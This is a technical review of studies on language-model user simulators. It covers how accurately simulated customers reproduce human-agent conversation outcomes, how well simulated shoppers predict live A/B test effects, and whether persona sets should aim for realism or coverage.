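Giving a simulated user a more human style can still make the agent's results less accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested several persona methods on Zhou's tasks. With GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulated user, the agent's success rate started 9 points above its rate with people. The method that made the model hardest to tell from a person lowered that rate to 22 points below the human figure.

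### What the averages hide

The four behaviour scores compare group averages, so they can't detect a loss of individual variation. For example, if a few people are always polite and most hardly ever are, the average might be 15% of turns. A simulator that makes every customer polite in 15% of turns would still get a perfect score. The calibration error has the same limitation because it compares success rates for groups of tasks, not individual people.

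*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measured the spread of behaviour using Zhou's human conversations. It reduced each conversation to 19 numbers, such as message length and the share of short replies. It then measured the distance from each human conversation to the nearest simulated one, and from each simulated conversation to the nearest human one. On a scale where 1 is best, people scored 0.62 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the model at the top of Zhou's index, scored 0.15. A low score could mean that the simulated customers were too similar, that they were all unlike people, or both.

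Kantharuban and Mueller provide more evidence about individuals. They looked at pairs of people who did the same task, where one succeeded and the other failed. When GPT-5.4 Mini played both customers without a persona, the outcomes differed for 30% of these pairs. Those differences were due to chance, since the simulator had no information about either person. When it received a description learned from each person's own conversation, the outcomes differed for 27%. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the figures were 34% without descriptions and 28% with them.

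The descriptions made the simulated customers write more like the people they represented. When the researchers swapped descriptions between conversations, a judge found fewer similarities. But imitating how someone writes was not enough to reproduce the agent's success with one person and failure with another.

### Why agents do better with simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by giving complete information early, cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and rarely getting frustrated. In one task, GPT-4o played a customer returning an air purifier. It explained in full sentences who it was and what it didn't know, and finished in three turns. A person doing the same task typed a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns.

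This explanation is plausible, but early disclosure may matter less than it seems. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the customer for a GPT-5.5 agent and checked whether they followed the benchmark's rules, including one to withhold information until the agent asks for it. Early disclosure occurred 480 times in 2,618 conversations. The agent's success rate was about 4 points lower in the conversations where it occurred. In successful conversations, early disclosure saved the agent about one tool call.

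The conversations compared may have differed in other ways, and GPT-5.5 may simply be good at asking for whatever is missing. Still, the comparisons are a reason to be careful with results such as those of *ARGUS* (2026), in which a simulated customer broke its rules in 48% to 61% of agents' successes with ordinary simulators. Many of those agents might have succeeded even if the customer had followed its rules.

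Patience could matter more. Chen points out that τ-bench's simulated customer ends the conversation only when its goal is met, so it doesn't give up on a slow or confused agent. Zhou's participants could stop whenever they thought the task was finished.

People also make mistakes that simulators don't. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users, while the agent alone caused 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

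### Do the two studies disagree?

Seshadri and colleagues found an average gap of 5 points between agents' scores with simulated and American customers, while in Zhou's study the gap reached 14. The choice of tasks explains some of the difference between the studies. Seshadri's study used equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty level, but the full retail benchmark has more easy tasks than hard ones, since GPT-4o solved 67.8% of it. The simulator mostly overestimated the agent's success on the easier tasks, so its overall error would probably be larger on the full benchmark.

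The studies also differ in the share of failures caused by customers. Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 21% of the failures in Zhou's human conversations to customers, compared with 62% in Seshadri's study. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the script well enough. The studies also used different agents, tasks and methods of assigning blame.

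This matters because all the participants were playing a role. Someone acting from a script can overlook a line about preferring PayPal, a mistake a real customer wouldn't make because they know how they want to be paid. Such errors make the agent's success rate with people look too low. But real customers may be angrier, less patient or less sure of what they want than paid participants, which could make the rate look too high. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the agent's 63.6% success rate with careful role-players may not match its rate with customers.

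Faulty benchmark tasks add to the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks, including the airline set, where nearly half the tasks have known problems. An impossible task lowers the agent's success rate with both people and simulators, which makes the gap between them look smaller. Kantharuban and Mueller left out tasks that the benchmark's developers had since removed, and the success rate with people was still only 61%. They attributed roughly a quarter of the remaining failures to the test environment rather than to the agent or the customer.

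### Results with newer models

Seshadri's agent, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and most of Zhou's simulators are also old. Newer models aren't necessarily better at playing customers. In Zhou's ranking, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, although scores tended to rise with ability among OpenAI's models.

Kantharuban and Mueller come closest to replicating Zhou and colleagues' study, because they used the same agent and human conversations. When the simulated users had no added persona, the agent succeeded 70% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini and 40% with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, compared with 61% with people. The published figures imply that the test environment caused about three-quarters of the failures with Gemini, which suggests a technical problem rather than a demanding simulated customer.

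*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap for a GPT-5.5 agent. The agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations with users simulated by three leading commercial models, and in 63.6% of conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with a GPT-5.2 agent. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap of about 20 points comes from comparing a newer agent with an older one. When two small models without assistant training simulated the users, the agent scored 15 to 16 points lower than with people.

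Jain and Sandhu had no human participants, but they show that the choice of simulator still matters with current agents. GPT-5.5's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 58.8% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer to 88.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each task only once with each simulator, so some of this 30-point range is noise. GPT-5.4 Mini was an easy customer in Kantharuban and Mueller's study but the hardest in this one, so the settings and the agent may matter as much as which model plays the customer.

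None of these studies checked whether simulated users rank several agents in the same order as people do. A simulator could reverse the ranking if it raises a weak agent's score more than a strong one's.

### When the customer disagrees with the verdict

Even when the customer is a person, τ-bench's automatic score poorly predicts whether that customer thinks the agent succeeded. Participants in Zhou's study were about as likely to report success in conversations that the benchmark failed as in those it passed. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the failed conversations, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the passed ones.

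Some of the disagreement comes from an option that let participants answer that the agent had failed because of shop policy and had explained this clearly. The benchmark scored 81% of the conversations with this answer as successes, because refusing was the correct outcome.

Participants could also misjudge whether the agent had succeeded, because they saw the conversation but didn't check the shop's database. They might not notice, for example, that the agent had refunded the wrong card. The benchmark would catch that mistake, but it would also fail an agent that solved the problem in a reasonable way the benchmark's designers hadn't expected.

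Having a language model rate the conversations doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations slightly lower than people did on task completion, but much higher on how human-like the agent was (by 1.11 points on a three-step scale) and higher on willingness to use it again.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* found a similar gap in 239 live chats between 36 people and two versions of an agent. The automatic verdict was that the two versions succeeded in 29.5% and 36.4% of chats, while participants reported that the agent completed the task in 56.0% and 62.6%. The second version scored about 7 points higher on both measures, so the automatic verdict was good enough to choose between the two, even though its success rates were far lower than those participants reported.

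## Can simulated shoppers predict the result of a live experiment?

In an A/B test, a shop assigns each visitor at random to the current version of a page or a changed one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in their behaviour too large to be chance must come from the change. Researchers call that difference the effect.

Effects in live experiments are often small. Suppose 10% of visitors add something to the cart on the old page and 11% do on the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a shop needs about 15,000 visitors per page. This helps explain why live tests can take weeks.

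A simulator can predict an effect without resembling shoppers in every respect, because

simulated effect − real effect = error on the new page − error on the old page.

If the simulator makes the same error on both pages, the errors cancel out when the pages are compared. The table shows the share of shoppers who add something to the cart, for real shoppers and for three invented simulators.

| | Old page | New page | Effect |
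|---|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 10% | 11% | +1 point |
| Eager simulator | 30% | 31% | +1 point |
| Unresponsive simulator | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Nearly accurate simulator | 10.6% | 10.4% | −0.2 points |

The eager simulator predicts the effect of the new page exactly, even though it has three times as many shoppers using the cart as there are in reality. The unresponsive simulator matches real behaviour on the old page but misses the effect. The nearly accurate simulator is off by only 0.6 points on each page but still ranks the wrong page higher.

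The simulator's bias cancels out only when the difference is measured in percentage points. One extra point is a relative increase of about 3% for the eager simulator but 10% for real shoppers, so a shop that calculates the relative increase from the simulation would underestimate the benefit.

### A filter panel on Amazon

*AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Amazon, Northeastern University and Pennsylvania State University, simulated a test that Amazon was also running with two million customers. The test compared the existing list of filters beside the search results with a shorter list that hid the less relevant ones. The researchers sent 500 simulated shoppers to each version of the live site.

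The simulated shoppers made 403 purchases with the old list and 414 with the new one. The paper reports a significant difference, with a chi-squared value of 5.51. A standard test on those counts gives a value of about 0.8, and chance would produce a difference that large or larger more than a third of the time.

*AGENT A/B* reports that the same design did better in the simulation and in the human test. But the paper gives neither the human results for the new design nor the size of the real effect. The evidence is therefore only that the direction matched in one experiment, which would happen by chance half the time.

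The paper does give human figures for the old design, and they differ considerably from the simulated ones. People averaged 15.96 actions per session, compared with 6.05 for the simulated shoppers, and searched more than four times as often. The simulated shoppers clicked on filters about 75% more often than people did (0.58 times per session against 0.33), although the researchers describe the two groups' use of filters as similar. That difference matters in a test of a filter panel, because a change to the filters probably has the largest effect on the people who use them most.

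### Theme changes on Shopify

Shopify, which hosts online shops, developed *SimGym* to compare two visual designs, called themes, for a shop. The first *SimGym* paper, from February 2026, argues that earlier studies had shown that simulators behave like shoppers, but not that they predict how real shoppers would respond to a change.

To build the personas, a program sorts a shop's recorded sessions into five groups by features such as length, searches and cart use. A language model then describes the buyers in each group by their price sensitivity, how much they explore, and their interest in premium, high-performance or ethical products. A budget shopper is someone who typically pays less than half the highest price they looked at. The simulated shoppers visit both themes in a live browser, and the researchers compare how often the shoppers add something to the cart in each theme.

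In this first version, the developers also set the share of simulated shoppers given a goal to buy to match each group's real add-to-cart rate. A realistic overall rate is therefore expected, so only the change between themes tests the simulator.

In the February study of 20 shops, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly for 69% of shops, and the correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.64. With so few shops, the true rate of correct predictions could plausibly be from about 47% to 85%. The correlation is better evidence because its plausible range, about 0.28 to 0.84, excludes zero.

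The real changes came from merchants who had switched themes, so the researchers compared customers before and after the switch rather than two randomly assigned groups. They excluded shops where promotions or price changes might have affected the result, but something else could still have changed at the same time.

A second *SimGym* paper, from May, used real A/B tests in 50 shops and gave the simulated shoppers screenshots as well as text. The simulation got the direction right in 77% of shops, with a plausible range of 66% to 87%, and the correlation was 0.55. Without screenshots, the figures were 70% and 0.49. The paper doesn't report how often the new theme won, so we can't tell what a program that always chose the new theme would have scored. Such a program couldn't produce a correlation, however, so the simulation provided some information about which changes helped more.

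These results cover only "skimmers", who accounted for 26% of all sessions and 65% of those in which the visitor didn't leave immediately. Real changes among skimmers correlated at 0.75 with changes across all sessions, so even a perfect forecast for skimmers would sometimes be wrong about the whole shop.

Personas mattered far more here than they did for predicting the next click. Removing the description of the buyer but keeping the shopping goal cut accuracy in predicting the direction of the result from 77% to 44%, and the correlation fell to 0.02. This may be because the descriptions include guidance on what to notice, such as discounts for budget shoppers and detailed specifications for those who care about performance. That guidance could make the simulator respond to a redesign even if the persona fits the shop's customers poorly.

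The February study tested this partly by using personas from similar shops. In the best run, these personas predicted the direction of the change correctly in 15 of 20 shops, the same number as the shops' own personas. But the slope of the line relating simulated and real changes was only 0.18, compared with 0.57 for the shops' own personas. A slope of 1 would mean that the changes were the same size on average. Knowing a shop's own customers seems to have helped mainly with predicting the size of the effect.

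Chance can also affect which theme looks better when a merchant runs the simulation only once. The February paper compared resampled results from two identical runs. With 700 simulated shoppers, the same theme did better in both sets of results in only about 73% of shops.

Shopify now offers *SimGym* to all eligible merchants as a research preview that recommends one of two themes. Shopify charges for each run, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The app averages 2.8 out of 5 across 43 reviews, but low ratings can reflect the price or technical faults as well as bad predictions.

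### Marketing tests at Amazon

A simulator can rate designs instead of shopping. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon, showed a language model screenshots of two designs and had it rate both from 1 to 10 as each of 935 personas. They compared the ratings with the results of 40 past marketing tests. The winning design was rated higher in 75% of the 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% of the 20 that measured subscriptions.

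When the model rated each design separately, accuracy fell to 40% and 45%. Rating both designs together was more accurate, even though a real visitor in an A/B test sees only one version. Rating them together lets the model compare them, and any general tendency to rate designs too highly cancels out.

These figures probably overstate how well the method would do on a typical test. The researchers started with more than 90 tests and kept only those with a fairly clear result. They also used the same 40 tests to choose the best way of asking and to measure its accuracy. Accuracy varied by model. With the same procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 78% of the tests and the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 in 60%, although the gap is less certain with so few tests.

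Hut and Masoero, also at Amazon, included inconclusive tests in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026). They simulated 67 past marketing tests, using 1,000 digital twins of real participants in each, and got the direction right 70% of the time. But always guessing that the new version was better would have been right 57% of the time, and the simulator tended to favour new versions.

The historical results were also noisy. Hut and Masoero estimate that if Amazon had run each test twice, the two results would have agreed on direction only 69% of the time. If each run finds the true direction with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability

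*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Setting this to 0.69 gives a *p* of about 0.81, so even someone who knew the true direction of every effect would match at most about 81% of the recorded results. With 67 tests, a score of 70% is hard to distinguish from that of a good constant guess, even though it looks respectable against a maximum of about 81%.

Having each simulated customer respond to both versions reduced the standard error by a factor of 2.4, which would otherwise take nearly six times as many customers. This reduces only the error due to chance. Adding more simulated customers can't correct systematic errors in the model's predictions of how people respond to a banner.

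### The five levels of *UserArena*

*UserArena*, from October 2026, lets researchers compare ordinary tests of realism with the result of a live experiment. Alibaba, which runs the marketplace Taobao, funded the work and employs some of the team. The others are at Leiden University, Renmin University of China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The benchmark's sessions contain 577,670 actions and cover 566,102 products. For 5,768 of the 11,010 users, it links about ten visits per user on average, so researchers can test whether a simulator keeps a shopper's habits from one visit to the next.

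The simulated shopper browses reconstructed pages and chooses from 13 types of action. It can open any product on the screen, including ones the real user ignored. Zhao and colleagues put all of each user's sessions in either the training or the test data, so the simulator was not trained on any shopper in the test.

They score simulators at five levels:

- **L0** checks whether the output is a valid action on the current page.
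- **L1** measures next-action accuracy in replay. It gives each type of action equal weight and leaves out scrolling, so always giving the same answer would score about 11% at most.
- **L2** uses rollout to compare how long sessions last and what shoppers do first after opening a product page.
- **L3** is population fidelity. It groups users by their past activity, tendency to buy and range of categories, then compares real and simulated behaviour within each group on eight measures, including session length, purchases and prices.
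- **L4** compares overall rates of clicking and adding to the cart, and how sessions end.

High scores at one level don't guarantee high scores at another. Agent4Rec matched Customer-R1 on population fidelity in single sessions, even though its next-action accuracy was 0.122, barely above the score for always giving the same answer. A simulator can open the wrong product at most steps and still open about the right number of products at about the right prices.

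### How OPTD trains a simulator

Zhao and colleagues also developed a training method called On-Policy Trajectory Distillation (OPTD). *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible output. *On-policy* means that the student practises on text it has generated itself. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on recorded actions, each with a short reason written by a larger model. One copy becomes the teacher and stays fixed, and another becomes the student.
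2. The larger model reads a shopper's complete recorded visits and summarises what the person wanted, such as elegant clothes from well-known brands. The summary leaves out particular products, prices, actions and outcomes, so it can't simply give away the next step.
3. The student receives one moment from a recorded session, without the summary or anything that happened later, and generates a reason and an action.
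4. The teacher receives the same moment and the summary. For each token that the student generated, the teacher calculates how likely every possible token was at that point.
5. The program limits the influence of the summary, because the student will never have one. It calculates the teacher's probabilities without the summary (*q*₀) and with it (*q*₁), then blends them in proportion to *q*₀^(1−λ) × *q*₁^λ. It uses the largest λ, up to 1, that keeps the blend within a fixed distance of *q*₀.
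6. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the blend. A smaller part of the training loss, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the student for reproducing what the real shopper did.

This gives the student model some reward for any action that the teacher model rates as plausible, so it should preserve a mix of behaviour better than a reward for exact matches.

Despite its name, the method is only partly "on-policy". The student learns from its own text, but every training example starts from a page that a real shopper reached. Training therefore leaves out the pages that the student's own earlier mistakes would lead to, where errors build up during rollout.

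In single-session tests, OPTD had the best score on all eight measures from L1 to L4. Over repeated visits, it was best on five of the eight.

### One live comparison

The most demanding test used two versions of the platform's product-ranking algorithm that the platform had already compared on real customers. Zhao and colleagues ran them with 10,000 simulated users, 5,000 for each version, and measured the change in clicks per product shown. They then divided the simulated effect by the real one, so 1 is a perfect match and a negative number would mean that the simulation got the direction of the change wrong. The table also gives the single-session scores of the simulators they trained.

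| Simulator | Next-action accuracy | Population fidelity | Simulated effect ÷ real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPTD | 0.320 | 0.869 | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.290 | 0.796 | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.311 | 0.738 | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.190 | 0.725 | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.250 | 0.642 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, no shopping training | – | – | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol | – | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | – | 2.154 |

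All eight simulators predicted the direction of the change correctly, but most were far off on its size. AlignUSER and the untrained Qwen model barely responded to the new algorithm, while OpenAI's two GPT-6 models responded too strongly. If the new algorithm really raised the click rate by one point, Customer-R1 would predict a rise of about 0.2 points and GPT-6-Luna about 2.2. A shop that needed a rise of half a point to justify the cost would reject the algorithm based on Customer-R1's forecast and accept it based on GPT-6-Luna's.

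The five trained simulators rank in the same order by population fidelity as by share of the real effect, but in a different order by next-action accuracy. This suggests that matching groups of shoppers is a better sign of a useful simulator than predicting individual clicks. However, the evidence comes from only five simulators and one experiment, and the pattern disappears with the population fidelity scores for repeated visits, where Customer-R1 scores lowest of the five.

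The appendix gives no error bars and doesn't report the size of the real effect, so readers can't tell how much of the ranking is due to chance. Suppose shoppers click on 5% of the products they see, the new algorithm adds half a percentage point, and each simulated user sees 30 products. Chance alone could then move each ratio by about 0.3 in either direction. The difference between STA and Customer-R1 would mean very little, and the positive signs for AlignUSER and the untrained model could easily be accidental. OPTD's lead would be more convincing but still uncertain.

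A single pair of algorithms also can't show whether a simulator can detect a bad change. A simulator that rated every new algorithm higher than the old one would have predicted the right direction here.

### Are simulators precise enough?

Yuxuan Lu, the first author of *AGENT A/B*, also led the study of Amazon sessions. Lu and colleagues concluded in that study that simulators were not yet precise enough for A/B testing. Their prompted models had low next-action accuracy, but this doesn't rule out predicting the result of an A/B test, because errors that affect both versions equally cancel out when the versions are compared.

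The comparisons with live tests are a better reason to accept their conclusion, at least for small effects. Benomar and colleagues also tested their method on public ratings of books, jokes and films, and it was more accurate when the difference between two items was larger. Most of the effects in Hut and Masoero's marketing tests were small, and the simulator had no clear advantage over simple guesses there. The results from *SimGym* suggest that simulated shoppers are more promising for testing large redesigns.

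Predicting the size of an effect is harder because simulators can err in either direction, so no single correction factor would work for all of them. Hut and Masoero's simulated customers and the GPT-6 models responded too strongly, while most of the trained simulators in *UserArena* responded too weakly. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) found that a model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the human effect in data from past tests at the media site Upworthy.

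Hut and Masoero tried to correct their simulator with data a shop already has. They simulated customers' behaviour in the period before each test, compared it with what those customers did, and fitted a correction. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error of the predicted effects by a factor of about 77.

That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the real effects were small and the simulated ones much too large, so almost anything that shrank the predictions would have reduced the error. Hut and Masoero don't report how well a forecast of no effect would have done. If the simulated answers are yes or no, as in their example, the correction multiplies every customer's response in a test by the same positive number, so it can change the size of the predicted effect but not which version is predicted to do better.

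Persson and colleagues, who work at the music-streaming company Spotify, set out when a correction would give the right answer. The shop first uses human data to learn what real outcome to expect for each kind of person and simulated outcome:

*μ*(*x*, *y*\*) = the average real outcome for people with traits *x* and simulated outcome *y*\*.

It then applies *μ* to the simulated shoppers in each version and takes the difference between the averages. The simulator doesn't have to match people's behaviour, because *μ* can correct a consistent bias. In the Upworthy data, a flexible correction of this kind closed the gap.

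Simulated shoppers, even with a correction learned from earlier data, can predict the result of a live experiment only if two assumptions hold. First, the simulated outcome must capture everything about the change that affects real people. If a new page loads slowly and annoys customers, but the simulator works from a screenshot, the corrected prediction will miss the harm. Second, the relationship between simulated and real outcomes must be the same in the new test as in the earlier data. A shop can check both assumptions against past experiments, but checking them for a new kind of change requires testing it on people. Persson and colleagues therefore describe experiments on language models as "correct only by assumption", and the assumptions are hardest to defend for the unfamiliar changes that a shop would most like to simulate.

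## Must simulated users be realistic, or is it enough that they vary?

The mix of customers in a test can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A succeeds with 90% of customers who state all their needs at once and 40% of those who reveal them slowly, while agent B succeeds with 75% and 70%. If a share *q* of customers are slow, A succeeds with 90 − 50*q* per cent and B with 75 − 5*q* per cent. A's lead is therefore 15 − 45*q* points, so B scores higher when *q* is more than one third.

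| Share who reveal their needs slowly | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% |
| One third | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Half | 65% | 72.5% |
| All | 40% | 70% |

If a simulator plays only customers who state everything at once, as over-cooperative models often do, A scores 15 points higher. But A is the wrong choice if half the shop's customers are slow to reveal their needs, and running more simulated conversations will only make the developer more confident in it.

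Developers can make the simulated users match real customers in kind and proportion. Or they can cover as many kinds of customer as possible, including rare and difficult ones, and make sure each keeps to the task, whether or not the mix is realistic. A realistic mix supports a claim about expected performance, such as "agent B will succeed with about 72% of our customers". Wide coverage supports a claim about robustness, such as "agent B succeeded with at least 70% of every type we tested, while agent A fell to 40% with one type". The robustness claim holds even if the mix is wrong, but the developer can't tell from it whether A's weakness affects half of all customers or one in a thousand.

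The mix of customers matters less if the developer only wants to choose between agents. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) treats support for that choice as a major criterion for a simulator used in evaluation. An agent that does better with every type of customer ranks higher under any mix, so the mix can change the ranking only if different agents do better with different types of customer.

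### Can a varied test be reweighted?

Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) make the best case for coverage in *Persona Generators*. They argue that rare users often cause the most serious failures, and that a test copying the real population includes too few of these users to reveal those failures. They add that if a set of personas covers everyone, a developer can always resample it later to match a particular population.

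Testing equal numbers of each kind of customer gives a more precise estimate for the rare kind. In a test of 200 conversations where 5% of customers are slow to reveal their needs, only ten conversations involve them, and A's 40% success rate with these customers has a standard error of about 15 points. With 100 conversations of each kind, the standard error is about 5 points. The developer can then weight the two results by the real shares to estimate expected performance.

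Weighting the simulated customers by type works only if the shop knows each type's real share of its customers and the simulated customers of each type behave like real ones. Weighting also can't restore a type that the simulator never produces.

Paglieri and colleagues start with a short description of a group of people, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London". A language model lists ways these people might differ, such as diet and budget, and a program spreads 25 personas across those differences. They use AlphaEvolve to find programs whose personas give the widest range of questionnaire answers. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions.

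In a comparison with 1,000 people who had taken a personality test, 100 of the resulting personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution. Personas based on US demographic statistics covered 51.5%, and a separate sample of people covered 91.1%. Of the 100 personas, 98% fell within the human range, so their variety wasn't just noise. But they still missed more than a third of the distribution, which resampling can't recover.

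The personas also reacted to an imaginary app that charges $140 a week for a fixed meal plan. They raised 76.9% of the problems found by any of the methods, compared with 70.5% for the demographic personas and 15.7% for personas that were only a name. One problem was that some older customers would need to order by landline. Looking for problems is a sensible use of varied personas, because a developer can check each complaint on its merits. However, the full list of problems came from simulated customers, so the percentages don't show how many of real customers' problems it includes.

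### Evolving customers from real conversations

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* aims for both realism and coverage. It also evolves a program, but scores it against real customer-service conversations, mainly those that Zhou and colleagues collected. For each task, the program writes ten sets of instructions for how the customer should behave, which are meant to leave the customer's goal unchanged. The simulated customers then talk to an agent.

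One score is the probability that a conversation came from a person, as estimated by a classifier trained on the 19 measures of behaviour described earlier. The other is coverage, the two-way comparison of human and simulated conversations. In each of up to 70 rounds, one language model reads the best and worst conversations and suggests improvements, and another rewrites the program. The table shows results for retail and airline tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the customer.

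| | Probability of being human | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Original simulator | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Ten personas from the evolved program | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The coverage scores aren't all comparable. The original simulator had one conversation per task, people had three and the persona methods had ten, and one conversation can't cover much. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of ten personas, where the evolved set had nearly twice the coverage of the other.

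Human judges found the evolved customers about as convincing as real people. Sixteen people read 87 conversations and judged the customer to be human in 80.4% of those with evolved personas, 80.0% of those with real people and 46.5% of those with the original simulator. The classifier could still often tell the evolved customers from people, so a simulated customer can seem human to a reader and still behave measurably differently from a real one.

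The researchers also checked whether the difficult behaviour came from the program they started with. They reran the search from a program that described only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers, and it did as well as the original. This suggests that the difficult behaviour came from the human conversations used for scoring.

The evolved program creates this variety in a less reassuring way. One version's prompt asks for "EXTREME CONTRASTS", tells the model to avoid average users, and suggests a stressed student and a lonely elderly person. In the published personas for one retail task, the classifier rated a frustrated retired teacher 97.5% likely to be human and a formal, meticulous legal clerk only 25%. The classifier learned to separate people from a formal, talkative simulator, so it may penalise any customer who writes that way, including real ones.

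Some of these instructions also interfere with the task. The customer wants to exchange a jacket for a red one with a half zip, but the retired teacher's instructions are to "forget" the half zip when giving the details. Another persona is told to forget a second request. If the customer never mentions these requirements, the agent fails, and a developer could mistake the customer's omission for a lack of robustness in the agent.

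### Does the customer keep to the task?

*UserProxyBench* measures this kind of problem. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 turn each simulated customer's instructions into pass-or-fail criteria, such as not inventing information and not giving up early. A second model checked the criteria, and Claude then graded the conversations. There are 2,141 criteria for 375 tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and banking. The score is

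(1/*N*) Σᵢ Πⱼ *cᵢⱼ*,

where *cᵢⱼ* is 1 if the customer meets criterion *j* in conversation *i* and 0 otherwise. Because of the product, one broken rule makes the whole conversation count as a failure. A customer who meets each of six criteria 97% of the time, independently, would score only about 83%.

Scores ranged from 59.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 86.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These differences don't show up in the agent's success rate. On telecom tasks, the same agent succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 Mini played the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47.4% of conversations and GPT-4.1 Mini in 73.7%. Across all the tasks, the customer broke a rule in 24.4% of the agent's successes. In one, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

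Some violations do affect the agent's score. When customers strayed from their goal, for example by stopping early or accepting an outcome they should have refused, the agent's success rate was about 51 points lower on average. These violations were much rarer than the early disclosure described above.

Jain and Sandhu don't claim that an obedient customer is realistic. The only human check was one author's review of ten tasks and 50 further criteria or judgements. The grading also misses some failures. A mechanical check found 54 telecom conversations in which the customer hadn't taken a required action, but 23 of those conversations had passed every criterion.

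Obeying the benchmark's rules can make a simulated user less realistic. Many real customers give their name and phone number at once, but the benchmark's rule against early disclosure forbids this. In the opening example, a perfectly obedient simulator would play only customers who reveal their needs slowly. Testing with it would favour agent B even for a shop where nearly everyone states their needs at once and agent A is better.

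### Shoppers with dealbreakers

Pruksachatkun and colleagues built the *CustomerSim* shoppers from personas in a dataset that matches US demographics, then added preferences and dealbreakers suited to each persona's age and background. One persona, Crystal, is 82 and wants jeans. She prefers a slim fit, but the jeans must cost under $50 and be machine-washable. Her list of acceptable products includes a baggy pair, because shoppers can compromise on preferences but not on dealbreakers. Some personas have requirements that none of the 468 products meet, so the right decision is to leave without buying.

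This design makes the shopper's decision easy to check, but its fixed rules leave little room for shoppers to change their minds as real customers do. It also means that the researchers choose the mix of requirements, even though the demographics are realistic.

The researchers trained the small model Gemma 3 on rewritten conversations about women's clothing, then used reinforcement learning to reward sound reasoning, human-like wording and decisions that fitted the persona. They report that the share of correct decisions rose from 41.7% to 65.2%. The gain seems to be larger than that, because the 41.7% includes women's clothing, where the untrained model was already right 81% of the time. On the other four product categories, the average rose from about 34% to 65%. Nearly all of that gain came before reinforcement learning.

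Training didn't make the simulated shopper sound more like a person. In 515 human conversations with a recommendation assistant, people gave an average of 2.99 criteria in their first message. Gemma gave 5.22 before training and 5.69 after. The comparison with people covers only wording, so it can't show whether simulated shoppers who obey their dealbreakers this strictly buy as often as real ones.

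### Shopper types and a real ranking reversal

*ShopperBench* (Ling, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well shopping agents adapt to ten types of shopper, such as the price-conscious planner and the gift-giver. The researchers, all at Amazon, derived the types from theories of consumer behaviour and from shopping instructions in WebShop, an earlier benchmark. A language model then rewrote the instructions to suit each type, for example by keeping a budget limit for a price-conscious shopper.

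One study compared three versions of an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first was given only the task, the second the task and a description of the shopper, and the third both of these plus rules for applying the description. Their success rates were 64.0%, 62.4% and 63.1% respectively. The two versions with the description scored higher on how well their behaviour suited the shopper (75.8% and 76.2%, against 71.9%), but a language model did that scoring.

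The benchmark's 240 tasks are spread unevenly across the shopper types, with 65 for quality-focused shoppers, 61 for price-conscious ones and only one for comfort-focused ones. Nothing suggests that this mix matches any shop's customers, and changing it can change which agent ranks higher. On the 25 tasks for environmentally aware shoppers, the agent that received only the description succeeded 84.0% of the time, and the one that knew only the task succeeded 70.7% of the time. If these shoppers made up a little over 20% of the test instead of 10%, and the other types kept their relative proportions, the agent with the description would overtake the one without it. The differences between types may be partly chance because each type has so few tasks, but developers can avoid relying on an arbitrary mix by reporting results for each type.

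Ling and colleagues compare their agents with people only on the number of steps taken. The fastest agent took a median of 16 steps, and people needed 62.5% fewer. This is some evidence about the agents' efficiency, but it can't show whether the simulated shoppers are realistic, because the people did the shopping themselves.

### When the variety is invented

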